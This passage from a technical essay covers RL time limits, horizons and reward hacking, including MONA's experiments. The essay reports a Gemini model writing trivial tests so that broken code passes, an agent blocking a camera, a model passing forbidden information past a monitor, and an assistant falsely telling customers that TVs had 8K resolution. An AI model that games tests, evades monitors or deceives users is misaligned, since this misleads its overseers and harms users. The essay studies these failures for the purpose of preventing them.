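The same method produced the hopping robot that kept going for the whole million-step test. The paper gives the length of its training episodes as 200 steps in the introduction and 300 in the description of the experiment, but either way the test was over 3,000 times longer than any training episode. A two-legged walker also did much better with bootstrapping than without.

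The dive disappears because the learner now counts its estimate of the future reward from the robot's position at the cut-off. That estimate is low when the robot is leaning too far forward, because the robot has been in the same position halfway through other episodes, where it fell and earned nothing more. Diving gains a few centimetres but loses the reward that further hopping would have earned.

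Reda and colleagues found the same benefit with a different algorithm, TD3. Bootstrapping at the 1,000-step limit helped most for a four-legged "ant" and a two-legged "half-cheetah", which reach the limit more easily than the other robots. The half-cheetah's episodes don't end when it falls, so they all end by truncation, and a standard learner wrongly treats each one as a true ending.

More recent work on legged robots treats the correction as necessary but gives less evidence about the size of its effect. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) brought the Soft Actor-Critic algorithm up to the level of PPO on seven simulated robots. They corrected the handling of time-outs, but they also changed the initial policy, the permitted range of actions and the way the learner adds up rewards over several steps, and they did not test the time-out correction by itself.

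### One loop, three values

The critic is the part of a learner that estimates the value function. Consider a loop that gives a reward of 0.5 per step, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and a time limit of 40 steps. For simplicity, assume the loop is a single state in which the agent spends the whole episode, as a robot does when it stands still for a bonus.

With $n$ steps left, a time-aware critic should arrive at

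$$0.5 \times \frac{1 - 0.99^{\,n}}{1 - 0.99}$$

which is about 4.8 when $n = 10$. A critic that bootstraps at the cut-off arrives at $0.5/(1-0.99) = 50$, whatever the clock shows. The two figures are consistent, since the 4.8 earned before the cut-off plus 50 discounted by ten steps, or 45.2, comes to 50.

A critic that has no time input but treats the cut-off as a real ending is trained as if each step had a 1-in-40 chance of ending the episode. Its estimate $v$ converges to the solution of $v = 0.5 + 0.99 \times \tfrac{39}{40}\,v$, which is about 14.4.

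| Steps left | Time-aware critic | Bootstrapping critic | Critic that confuses the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 16.6 | 50 | 14.4 |
| 10 | 4.8 | 50 | 14.4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50 | 14.4 |

The 14.4 depends on the learning method and the time limit, not just on the loop. If the learner averaged complete returns instead of bootstrapping from step to step, it would get about 9.0. If the limit were 1,000 steps, the step-by-step learner would get about 45, because it would rarely reach the cut-off. Rare cut-offs also explain why the mistake can go unnoticed in tasks with long limits. Pardo and colleagues give rarely reached time-outs as one reason why agents without a clock often do reasonably well.

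The training log records a total reward of 20 for the episode under all three treatments. Only the bootstrapping critic estimates what the loop would earn without the time limit.

### A better warning and a stronger incentive

The estimate of 50 helps an auditor, but training also uses it to determine which actions to reinforce. Partial-episode bootstrapping therefore makes a repeating exploit easier to see in the critic's value estimates, but also strengthens the agent's incentive to repeat it.

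The effect is large enough to reverse what the agent learns. In the earlier example, the loop takes ten steps to reach, and honest play earns 10 at step 20 and then terminates. Under a 25-step limit with $\gamma = 0.99$, a time-aware learner values the loop at about 6.3 from the start of the episode and honest play at about 8.3, so it learns to finish the task. A bootstrapping learner also values honest play at about 8.3 but values the loop at about 45, so it learns to loop even though the time limit was supposed to make looping unprofitable.

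As the agent switches from finishing to looping, its recorded reward per episode would drop from 10 to 7.5. An engineer who watches only that curve would probably suspect unstable training, since reward hacking normally shows up as a rising score. Two other quantities that are easy to record would point to the looping. The critic's estimates climb, and the share of episodes that end by truncation rises from zero to 100%.

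The time limit can greatly affect reported scores. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025) compared several implementations of PPO on 56 Atari games. One used an older library whose default allowed episodes of more than 108,000 frames, while two others stopped at 108,000. In Atlantis, the implementation with longer episodes averaged about 2.09 million points, and the others averaged less than 0.95 million. With the 108,000-frame cap, its average fell to 0.85 million, but in Tennis its average rose from −14.2 to −3.9. Each agent was scored under the limit it trained with, so these differences reflect both what the agents learned and how long they had to earn points.

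An engineer can use a critic to check for a reward loop without giving the policy an incentive to exploit it, because a critic can estimate the value of a fixed policy without changing it. The engineer can freeze a suspicious policy, or write a script that carries out the suspected loop, and train a bootstrapping critic on the resulting episodes. If the critic's values far exceed the logged returns, much of the policy's reward lies beyond the cut-off. This is desirable for a robot that is supposed to walk indefinitely, but if the task is supposed to finish, it is a reason to fix the reward before training further.

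### States the agent has never left

Bootstrapping replaces missing rewards with an estimate, which needs some basis in experience. Pardo and colleagues say the method requires reliable predictions at the cut-off, and that these depend on exploration and varied starting states.

Bootstrapping at the time limit can still miss a deferred cost if the agent never continues past the state where the episode is cut off. Take the earlier example of an action that gains 5 immediately and loses 20 forty steps later. Suppose the limit is 30 steps, every episode begins in the same state, and the agent takes the action on its first step. A learner updates its estimate for a state when the agent moves on from it, but the agent never moves on from the state it reaches at step 30. In a table of values, that state's entry keeps its initial value, commonly zero, and bootstrapping from zero gives the same target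 as treating the cut-off as termination. The learner therefore values the action at +5 even though it bootstraps correctly. A neural network would instead extrapolate the state's value from similar states, which may or may not be more accurate.

Starting some episodes later in the process, for instance 20 steps after the action, fixes this. The agent then receives the penalty within the limit, the estimates for the preceding states become negative, and further updates carry the penalty back past the old cut-off to the action. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the estimate eventually reaches −8.4. This works only if something in the state still shows that the agent took the action. Otherwise, varied starts don't help the learner connect the damage with its cause.

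Hopping and looping are the easy cases because their states recur. A robot's posture at step 300 is much like its posture at step 150, so the learner already has data on what follows. The set-up exploit is harder because it takes 35 preparatory steps. If every episode starts from the beginning and lasts 25 steps, training never reaches the exploit, and the critic has no data from which to predict it.

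Reda and colleagues measured how badly learning can transfer to unfamiliar states. A two-legged walker trained from a nearly fixed starting pose scored 2,459 when tested from that pose, but about 10 when its joints could start anywhere in their range. A walker trained on the full range of poses scored 585 in the same wide-range test. The half-cheetah was an exception, since the version trained from a narrow range of poses did slightly better on the wide range than the version trained there. These scores measure policies rather than value estimates, but a critic learns from the same narrow set of states. Varied starts also usually made the task harder to learn.

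### "Terminated" and "truncated" in code

A learner can apply the right target only if the environment reports why an episode ended. The Farama Foundation's *Gym Migration Guide* sets the old and new calculations side by side. Code written for early versions of Gym typically used the single "done" signal:

```
target = reward + (1 - done) * gamma * next_value
```

The corrected version replaces one word:

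```
target = reward + (1 - terminated) * gamma * next_value
```

In both lines the signal equals 1 when true and 0 otherwise, so a true signal removes the future value. When the time limit interrupts the loop that earns 0.5 per step, the old line gives a target of 0.5 and the new line gives $0.5 + 0.99 \times 50 = 50$.

Before version 0.26, Gym reported whether a time limit had ended an episode, but only in a supplementary field that many programmers never read. According to the Farama Foundation, developers suggested less disruptive fixes, such as a "done" value that carried the reason for the ending but still behaved like an ordinary true-or-false signal. The maintainers rejected this because old programs would have kept running with the error still in them. The new interface returns five items instead of four, so a program that expects four has to change.

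The "truncated" signal also covers interruptions that have nothing to do with time. The Farama Foundation gives the example of a robot leaving its permitted area, when the boundary is a physical restriction and not part of the task. Human intervention can also interrupt an episode. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), a human expert could stop a robot with an emergency button. When the researchers marked these stops as terminations, the policy learned to avoid them above all else and its success rate collapsed, even though the additional reward was zero throughout. They marked the stops as truncations instead, so that the learner still counted the value of the next state.

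Even when a library reports termination and truncation separately, the designer still has to decide whether the time limit is part of the task. Gymnasium's default wrapper reports every expired limit as truncation, so the designer of a task with a built-in limit has to override it. Gymnasium also has a wrapper that lets the agent observe the time. In the robotics simulator Isaac Lab, the designer makes the choice with a setting called `is_finite_horizon`. *Source code for isaaclab.envs.direct_rl_env_cfg* sets it to false by default, which means that the learner bootstraps at time-outs. The setting determines which signal the learner receives, but not whether the agent can observe the time.

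A program can read both signals correctly and still bootstrap from the wrong state. Many simulators reset as soon as an episode ends and return the first state of the next one. Sabatini and colleagues point out that the learner needs the state from just before the reset. Otherwise, a robot that is falling when time runs out is credited with the value of standing upright at the start, which makes a final dive more attractive than it was under the original bug. *rl-triton* (2026) describes fast software for these calculations that stops all information from passing between episodes and requires the program to supply a continuation value at each truncation.

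Sabatini and colleagues point out that when an algorithm reuses old data, a stored estimate of the last state's value goes out of date as the critic and the policy change. They therefore store the state itself and recalculate its value at every update.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the distinction between termination and truncation the most consequential implementation detail in the field. This claim is easier to believe for tasks such as half-cheetah, where every episode reaches the time limit, but it may be too strong for tasks in which agents seldom reach it.

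### Running past the limit instead

An engineer who does not trust the critic can let some episodes run past the time limit and observe the missing rewards directly. Because later rewards are discounted, the engineer can calculate how long those episodes need to run. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues, 2026) derives an extended step limit to get accurate returns for training a critic before the main training begins.

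Suppose no reward is larger than $r_{\max}$ in size. If an episode runs for $n$ steps beyond the ordinary limit $T$, the discounted reward still missing, as seen from step $T$, is at most

$$\frac{r_{\max}\,\gamma^{\,n}}{1-\gamma}$$

From any earlier step the missing amount counts for even less. Setting this bound equal to a tolerance $\tau$ and solving for $n$ gives the extended limit, rounded up to a whole step:

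$$T^{\text{ext}} = \left\lceil\, T + \frac{\ln\!\big(\tau(1-\gamma)/r_{\max}\big)}{\ln \gamma} \,\right\rceil$$

With rewards of at most 1, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a tolerance of 1, the fraction is $\ln(0.01)/\ln(0.99) \approx 458.2$, so 459 extra steps are enough. Without them, the cut-off could omit up to 100 units of discounted reward. The number of extra steps does not depend on $T$, but it rises sharply with $\gamma$, from 22 at $\gamma = 0.9$ to 6,905 at $\gamma = 0.999$.

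Across 15 simulated robot tasks, Kernbach and colleagues found that the extended limit reduced the number of environment steps needed to reach a target score by 10.4%. They used it only in the episodes for pretraining the critic, which they collected with a fixed policy. An auditor could use the same procedure to measure how much reward a fixed policy gets from a loop after the usual cut-off, without reinforcing the loop.

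For a deferred penalty, the guarantee depends on the value used for $r_{\max}$. A penalty of 20 that nobody has observed would raise the requirement from 459 extra steps to 757. An auditor should therefore set $r_{\max}$ from the reward's definition, including its worst penalty, and not from the largest value in the training log.

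## Choosing how far ahead training looks

An engineer can change the optimization horizon without changing the episode length. A short horizon keeps the agent from learning exploits that need preparation. It also leaves later harm out of training, so behaviour that does damage slowly looks better than it is. Some researchers recommend shorter horizons and others longer ones, largely because they are concerned with different exploits.

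### Replacing learned foresight with approval

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind make the case for a short horizon. They distinguish single-step reward hacking, where one undesired action earns a high reward, from multi-step reward hacking, where the high return depends on at least two steps that would not be enough separately. Flattering a user in a single reply is single-step hacking, while set-up exploits, such as blocking a camera so that a later action escapes notice, are multi-step.

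They expect multi-step hacking to be much harder to detect, partly because early actions can spoil the evaluation of later ones. People may also be unable to understand a long strategy. In AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, top players at first thought the program's move 37 was a blunder. Winning at Go has an exact definition, so the strange move was simply good. When the reward may be flawed, an overseer cannot tell whether an equally strange strategy is brilliant or a hack.

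In ordinary training, the agent learns to choose the action $a$ in state $s_i$ that maximizes

$$r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\,[\,v(s_{i+1})\,]$$

where $v$ is the value function. The second term allows a reward at the end of an episode to reinforce an action at its start. MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, puts an overseer's prediction in its place:

$$r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a)$$

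Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's future prospects. The overseer can be a person, a trained reward model or a hand-written rule. Both $v$ and $r^A$ describe the future, but the learner estimates $v$ from what followed earlier actions, while the overseer judges an action without seeing its results.

Suppose blocking a camera now would let the agent collect an extra reward ten steps later. Under MONA, that later reward does not reinforce the blocking. The overseer does not have to recognize the trick, because blocking the camera earns nothing unless the overseer sees some use in it. Farquhar and colleagues prove a formal version of this with a causal diagram. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, but a MONA agent has one to control only the immediate outcome,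 the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. A MONA agent can therefore still gain by manipulating the approval, for instance by convincing a human rater that a bad action will turn out well.

Training with a short horizon can still produce far-sighted behaviour. If the approval equals the value function of an optimal policy, MONA finds an optimal policy. If the approval comes from an expert's value function, the agent does at least as well as the expert, because in every state it picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards. The proofs of both results assume perfect optimization and exact values, so in practice the quality of the approval limits how good the agent can become.

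### From one step to the whole episode

Engineers can also choose a horizon between these extremes. With what Farquhar and colleagues call M-step myopia, the agent maximizes its reward over a window of $M$ steps, plus the overseer's approval at the end of the window:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} \gamma^{k}\, r^I_{i+k} \;+\; r^A_{\text{end}}$$

Setting $M = 1$ gives MONA. If $M$ covers the whole episode, the approval has nothing left to predict and the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

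Unlike discounting, the window gives rewards beyond its end no direct weight, however large they are. The agent could still learn a hack longer than $M$ steps. Preparing for a long hack might happen to bring high reward within the window, which would bring the agent close enough to learn the rest. When $M$ is above 1, later rewards also shape the agent's later actions, which affect the reward for its earlier actions. Farquhar and colleagues expect this indirect influence to be milder than ordinary optimization but say its effects are hard to predict.

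A longer horizon does not always earn more reward. In a three-step problem constructed to show this, an agent that looks one step ahead gets the best possible return, 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead gets −91. The choice that looks worse over two steps is best over three, and the one-step agent makes it by luck.

### The camera gridworld

In the Camera Dropbox gridworld, an agent moves around a 4×4 board with two boxes and a hole in one corner. Its task is to push one box into the hole. A camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes in and −0.01 for each step. Episodes last up to 50 steps. The hack is to block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole, and then push in the blocking box.

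From a hypothetical starting position, the intended solution takes 5 steps and returns 0.95, while the hack takes 15 steps and returns 1.85. Without any approval, a horizon of 4 steps or fewer includes only the step penalty, so the agent has no reason to approach the hole. A horizon of 5 to 14 steps includes the reward for one box but not for two, and the quickest way to get one reward is the intended solution. With a horizon of 15 steps or more, the hack has the higher return.

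As Farquhar and colleagues increased the horizon from 1 to 50 steps, the agent first failed the task, then solved it as intended, and then hacked the reward. They used value iteration, which calculates the best action in every state from a table, so the changes did not come from unlucky training runs.

Good approval removes the failures at short horizons. The researchers calculated approval from the value function of a policy that pushes in exactly one box, and with this approval an agent with a one-step horizon solved the task as intended. When they added random noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but even with a lot of noise they could find a horizon that gave strong performance without hacking. In this gridworld, an agent with no approval avoided hacking better than one with very noisy approval, although it needed a longer horizon to solve the task.

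They repeated the comparison with a neural network trained by PPO. Averaged over ten runs, ordinary training converged on the hack and MONA on the intended behaviour. To check whether MONA had only kept the agent from ever trying the hack, they started MONA training from a policy that always hacked. The agent unlearned the hack and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as it had needed from scratch. MONA therefore removed the incentive to hack, at least when the approval came from someone who already knew the right policy.

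### A model that writes its own tests

Farquhar and colleagues also trained a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on short programming problems. In the first step of each episode, the model writes ten tests for the problem. In the second, it writes code and earns a reward equal to the share of those tests that the code passes. A frozen copy of the model scores the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but not for how well they cover the problem. This score counts a tenth as much as the code reward.

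The model can exploit this by writing tests that are correct but so easy that almost any code passes, with little or no loss in its test score. The exploit needs both steps, because easy tests earn no extra reward until the model submits code.

Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards, but ordinary training passed the code reward back to the test-writing step, while MONA trained that step on the test score alone. Each method had ten runs with different random seeds. Ordinary training reached a higher training reward, but its code did worse than MONA's on held-out tests that the model had not written. An engineer who compared only the training curves would therefore have chosen the method that produced worse code.

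The transcripts show the exploit developing. After 300 to 400 training steps, both models were writing better code, but the ordinary model's tests were already narrower. One problem asked for a function that capitalizes the first and last letter of every word in a string. None of the ordinary model's test inputs had more than one word, while MONA's included whole sentences. After about 500 steps, the ordinary model answered a sorting problem with code that returned the list unchanged, and its tests were ten copies of a single test whose list was already in order. Later its code returned a constant. The narrow tests appeared before hacking was clearly visible in the training curves.

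The set-up made this exploit more attractive than it might be elsewhere. A penalty of 0.002 per character favoured returning the list unchanged over sorting it. Gemini was already too good at such problems for training to improve it, so the prompt told the model that it was a "bad programmer" who should write an incorrect solution. Farquhar and colleagues believe that this subtly changed the model's exploration. The episodes also had only two steps, far fewer than the longest exploit attempts in *SWE-Marathon* took.

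In a loan-approval task, ordinary training taught the model to pass forbidden information from one step to the next without alerting a monitor, but MONA did not. A further experiment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to collude, but the agents tried several ways of colluding and never settled on one, so there was no lasting hack for MONA to prevent.

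### What a one-step horizon does not prevent

MONA does not prevent single-step hacks. In the programming task, the model could, in a single step, write code that recognizes each test input and returns the expected answer. How much hacking fits into one step depends on what the designer counts as a step, such as one reply or one web request. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately.

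Repeating exploits can also survive a one-step horizon. The loop described earlier takes ten unrewarded steps to reach and then gives a reward of 0.5 per step. With a one-step horizon, the agent has no incentive to seek out the loop, but if it gets there by chance, it receives an immediate reward for every step it stays. To make the agent leave, the overseer's approval would have to favour leaving by more than 0.5.

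MONA may also reduce performance. An agent trained with it would struggle to learn a move like AlphaGo's move 37, because human overseers would not have approved of it in advance. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA for the systems of the time. They thought better monitoring and fixing the reward would usually be enough, except where a developer could not tolerate even rare hidden failures.

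The approval must also not depend on outcomes. In one version of the loan task, the researchers let a frozen model finish the episode after the trained model's action and used the resulting reward as approval. The trained model soon learned to write summaries that steered the frozen model's decision, and multi-step hacking returned. Training still looked only one step ahead, but the approval now included the later reward. Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of constructing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. The safest is for overseers to predict how they would finish the task themselves and whether the action would help. At the other extreme, they play out the full episode and use its final reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

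Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested what happens when a trained classifier provides the approval. He first checked the original result against the data that DeepMind had released:

| Training method | Hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO (released data) | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval (released data) | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (Heath's best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

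The top two rows confirm the published contrast but are not a fresh replication, because Heath did not repeat the full PPO training. For the learned approval, he trained one classifier to predict intended behaviour and another to predict hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as the reward. The agent never hacked, but it mostly failed the task, and Heath notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. His training runs lasted 768 to 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. His second classifier also needs labelled examples of the hack, but MONA is meant for cases where the overseer cannot recognize a hack.

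Nobody knows yet how well these results carry over to language-model agents that take many steps. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists MONA among the remedies for such agents. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) leaves multi-turn training to future work but suggests that hacking may be more pronounced there because a model can spread an exploit over several intermediate actions.

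### When the harm comes after the reward

A short horizon makes exploits with delayed losses more attractive. In the earlier example, an action gains 5 and loses 20 forty steps later, so an optimization horizon of 40 steps or fewer includes only the gain, however long the episode lasts. Under MONA, the overseer has to foresee the loss and subtract it, but a language model can influence what its overseer foresees.

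*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. People usually judge an answer before they have experienced its consequences, so the model can earn a better rating by making people too optimistic about them. In one test case, a shopping assistant trained this way told a customer that two televisions had the required 8K resolution, although neither did.

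Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS) remedies this by delaying the rating. A simulated customer talks to the assistant and decides whether to buy. Another language model then simulates the outcome, such as whether the product meets the customer's requirement, and the evaluator rates the conversation after that. Liang and colleagues keep the assistant's claims out of this simulation, so a false claim that persuades the customer to buy the television does not make the simulated television any better.

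During training, language models played the customers and evaluators. When feedback was immediate, satisfaction ratings rose steadily while the customers' true utility fell below zero. The researchers then tested the trained assistants on 200 people, who rated the service after the conversation and again after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after simulated outcomes |
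|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Utility is −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and at most 1 for a suitable product, with less for overpaying. Both assistants get almost the same ratings before the outcome, so a company that collected only those ratings would have seen no problem. Liang and colleagues warn that a simple simulation may not be enough for decisions whose effects unfold over several stages.

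Farquhar and colleagues reply that RLHS addresses sycophancy, which is a single-step hack, and that feedback based on outcomes encourages multi-step hacks. Their evidence is the loan experiment in which the trained model learned to steer a frozen one. They think it is safer to keep the overseer's judgment independent of outcomes and to address single-step hacks separately, with better tools for evaluating individual answers.

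The two results are compatible because the tasks differ in what the model can tamper with. A shopping assistant cannot change the resolution of a television, so checking the outcome exposes a false claim. The agent in Camera Dropbox can block the camera meant to record the outcome, and checking the outcome then rewards the tampering. Outcome-based feedback is therefore the better choice unless the agent can affect the measurement, in which case MONA is better. Many tasks for language-model agents contain both risks. For example, a coding agent might mislead its user about what a program does and also weaken its tests.

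### Three effects of a longer horizon

The same disagreement exists in research on systems that influence people's preferences, such as recommender systems. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain it in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* by separating three effects of the optimization horizon. They measure a system's effect on a person against what would have happened if the system had done nothing. In the examples below, the person judges each step by the preferences they hold at that moment.

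A longer horizon can make more kinds of influence possible. If changing someone's mind takes $N$ steps, a system trained with a horizon shorter than $N$ cannot carry out the whole plan during training, which is how a short horizon prevents set-up exploits.

A longer horizon can also make influencing a user worthwhile even when it lowers reward at first. In one example, a system can leave a user, Bob, alone for a reward of 10 per step, or show him conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes the first conspiracy theory, which gives a reward of −100, but it changes his preferences, and every later one gives +100. Over two steps, the conspiracy theories return 0 and leaving Bob alone returns 20. Over three steps, they return 100 and 30. Carroll and colleagues prove that for a class of simple cases with one permanent change of preferences, a system will always have an incentive to cause the change if it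 raises the long-run average reward and the horizon is long enough. For the same reason, exploits that can be repeated earn more than honest play once the horizon is long enough.

But a longer horizon can also reveal delayed harms. Clickbait raises a user's engagement immediately, so it is the best choice for a system that looks one step ahead, but it becomes a bad choice over a longer horizon because it lowers the user's trust. Carroll and colleagues report that this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

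These effects can combine, so an incentive may exist only at intermediate horizons. In another of their examples, doing nothing gives a reward of 1 per step. Influencing the person gives a reward of −10 on each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero.

| Horizon | Return from influence | Return from doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 15 | 19 | 15 |
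| 16 | 15 | 16 |

Influence earns more reward at horizons of 6 to 15 steps, so an engineer who changed the horizon from either 5 or 20 steps to 10 would create an incentive for influence.

A real system may offer several kinds of influence that start to increase reward at different horizon lengths. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical recommender whose designers lengthen the horizon to discourage clickbait. The longer horizon then lets the system learn to make users addicted. An auditor therefore has to check for new exploits whenever the horizon changes, even if the change eliminated the old one.

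The effect of a horizon also depends on whether it sets the length of the episode or a window that moves with the agent, as in Lattimore and Hutter's example of the endlessly postponed reward. Carroll and colleagues describe an agent that can stay where it is for a steady reward or leave for a larger one and get nothing afterward. It leaves on the last step of a ten-step episode, but never leaves if it always plans ten steps ahead. Shortening the episodes can therefore affect an exploit differently from shortening the window.

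### Incentives that cross the boundary

An agent trained with a one-step horizon may still take the future into account. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish between incentives that are present and incentives that are revealed. An incentive is present if acting on it would improve performance, and revealed if the learning method can detect it. A short horizon is supposed to hide incentives that are still present, but other parts of the training process can reveal them.

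They test this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected on the last step | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated on the last step | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. The researchers set $\gamma = 0$, so only the current reward counts and the agent should always defect. Cooperation counts as a failure in this test because it shows that the agent has learned to give up current reward for a larger reward later.

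A simple learning algorithm passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common method that trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations and frequent replacement, the agents often learned to cooperate. Each agent still learned only from immediate rewards, but the replacement step favoured agents that were benefiting from their own earlier cooperation.

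Q-learning sometimes failed even without a population. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent cooperated most of the time. It usually repeated its previous action, so it mostly saw cooperation follow cooperation, for a reward of 0, and defection follow defection, for −0.5. Its estimates for the two actions stayed close together, although defecting always pays more at any moment. The failure depended on a particular initialization, and the agent always learned to defect with an ordinary one.

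Ending an episode excludes later rewards from the return, just as setting $\gamma = 0$ excludes rewards after the current step. This removes the agent's incentive to affect those later rewards only if the reset also erases the effects of its actions, or if nothing in the training process responds to those effects. A simulator usually resets completely, but a recommender system serves the same users in the next episode, and its earlier recommendations may have changed their preferences.

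Engineers can unintentionally undo the effect of a short horizon when they choose which agent to keep. Implementations of MONA for neural networks cut each attempt into one-step episodes before the update. If an engineer trains ten such agents and keeps the one with the highest total reward over the full attempt, this favours any agent that happens to have found a multi-step exploit. Engineers can avoid this by choosing between the agents with a held-out measure, like the independent tests in the programming experiment.

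Krueger and colleagues also tried moving each agent to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another agent received the benefit of its cooperation. This reduced cooperation to nearly its original level in most settings, but agents in a population of ten with replacement after every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time. They also tested the method in a simulated news recommender, where showing an article changed users' interests and their loyalty to the service. Population-based training made the recommender predict clicks more accurately but also change users more, and swapping environments did not noticeably reduce the change in users. They think the method was unsuitable here because the copies had developed different user populations, so an agent that suited one copy could be wrong for the next.

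## Checking what an agent gains by ending or prolonging an episode

A time limit caps an episode's length, but in many tasks the agent can end the episode sooner by finishing the job, falling over, hitting a wall or announcing that it is done. Termination replaces every later reward with zero, so the agent loses by ending the episode if those rewards would have been positive and gains if they would have been negative, whether or not it has done what the designer wanted.

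### The sign of the reward per step

If a designer adds a constant $c$ to the reward on every step, an undiscounted episode of $L$ steps returns $cL$ more. When all episodes have the same length, every policy gains the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change. When the agent controls $L$, a positive constant favours long episodes and a negative one favours short ones. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls these effects survival bias and termination bias.

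Termination bias can arise, for example, in a task that needs 30 steps and gives a bonus of 15 at the end. To encourage speed, the designer subtracts 1 from the reward at each step. The agent can also quit at any time for a single penalty of 10. Finishing returns $15 - 30 = -15$ and quitting on the first step returns −10, so the best policy is to quit immediately.

| Time limit | Idle until the cut-off | Quit at once | Finish |
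|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −5 | −10 | impossible |
| 20 | −20 | −10 | impossible |
| 40 | −40 | −10 | −15 |

With fewer than ten steps left before the cut-off, idling costs less than quitting. An agent trained under a limit of 5 therefore never quits, and its logs contain no sign of the fault. This could easily mislead an engineer who begins with short episodes that start close to the goal. From five steps away, finishing returns +10, so the agent learns to finish and all looks well. Once the episodes get longer and start further back, quitting becomes the best choice from any position more than 25 steps from the goal. (A learner that bootstraps at the cut-off would find the fault even under the short limit, since at $\gamma = 0.99$ it values endless idling at −100.)

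The designer can raise the bonus above 20, raise the quitting penalty above 15, or lower the step cost below about 0.83. These thresholds are for a task that takes 30 steps. A harder version that takes 60 would make quitting attractive again, so the calculation should use the slowest honest solution the designer still wants.

If the agent instead earns 1 per step, finishing at step 30 gives a return of 45, while waiting beside the goal and finishing on the last step of a 100-step episode gives 115. Delaying increases the return whenever the limit is above 30 steps. The hopping robot could do well by standing still for its survival bonus for the same reason.

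In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found this fault in reward functions written by a language model. In one of their gridworlds, the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One generated function added 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles and reached the goal only about 5% of the time. Their automatic check flags any reward function that produces an average return above 0.5 with a success rate below 20%. An agent that only circles needs more than 25 forward steps to exceed 0.5, so the check would have missed the fault if episodes had been too short for that many steps.

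The check also raises false alarms. When Wang and colleagues repeated some runs without it, success on another task rose from 71% to 100%, though the size of that gain is uncertain with only three runs per setting. They suspect the check had been prompting revisions to reward functions that didn't need them. A low success rate early in training is weak evidence of hacking by itself.

### Agents that decide when they are done

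Language-model agents often choose when to stop, and designers have run into biases toward both stopping too early and continuing too long. *RLVP* (2026) describes an "inaction trap", in which an agent penalised for each unproductive step finds that the easiest way to avoid the penalty is to take no steps. Its remedy is to keep a reward for the outcome, which gives the agent a reason to act, and to pair each penalty with credit for the behaviour that should replace the penalised one. *T1* (2026), a method for training agents that work at a computer's command line, rewards an agent for the number of tests it passes. This can encourage the agent to keep going just to pass a few more, so the developers monitor how many turns it takes.

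*Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a small change to the reward for stopping had a measurable effect. The model generates an image, inspects it, and then either edits it or outputs DONE. In the main version, DONE on an incorrect image receives a penalty of 0.5, while DONE on a correct one receives only the ordinary reward for image quality. If the model assigns probability $p$ to the image being correct, the expected penalty for stopping is $0.5\,(1-p)$, which is zero only when the model is certain the image is correct.

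The researchers then added a bonus for a correct DONE and a penalty of 0.5 for editing an image that was already correct. With these changes, stopping broke even when the model was 50% confident that the image was correct. Final accuracy fell from 82% to 79%, and in 112 of the 116 remaining failures the model had declared an incorrect image done. The comparison used a single random seed, so the three-point drop could partly be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the pattern of failures, because the lower break-even point would be expected to encourage premature stopping.

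### The robot that avoided finishing

An agent can also prolong an episode by interfering with whatever would end it. In a gridworld from Farquhar and colleagues, the agent did this by blocking the camera. *Achieving Goals using Reward Shaping and Curriculum Learning* (Anca, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) reports another case, in which a robot undid its own correct work.

Researchers trained a simulated arm to stack cubes, starting with one cube that counted towards the goal and adding another whenever accuracy passed 90%. An episode ended when every cube that counted was in place, or at the time limit. The arm received a one-time bonus for each cube it placed and a further reward for completing the goal. It also incurred penalties on each step, mainly for the distance from the cubes to their targets and from the gripper to the cubes.

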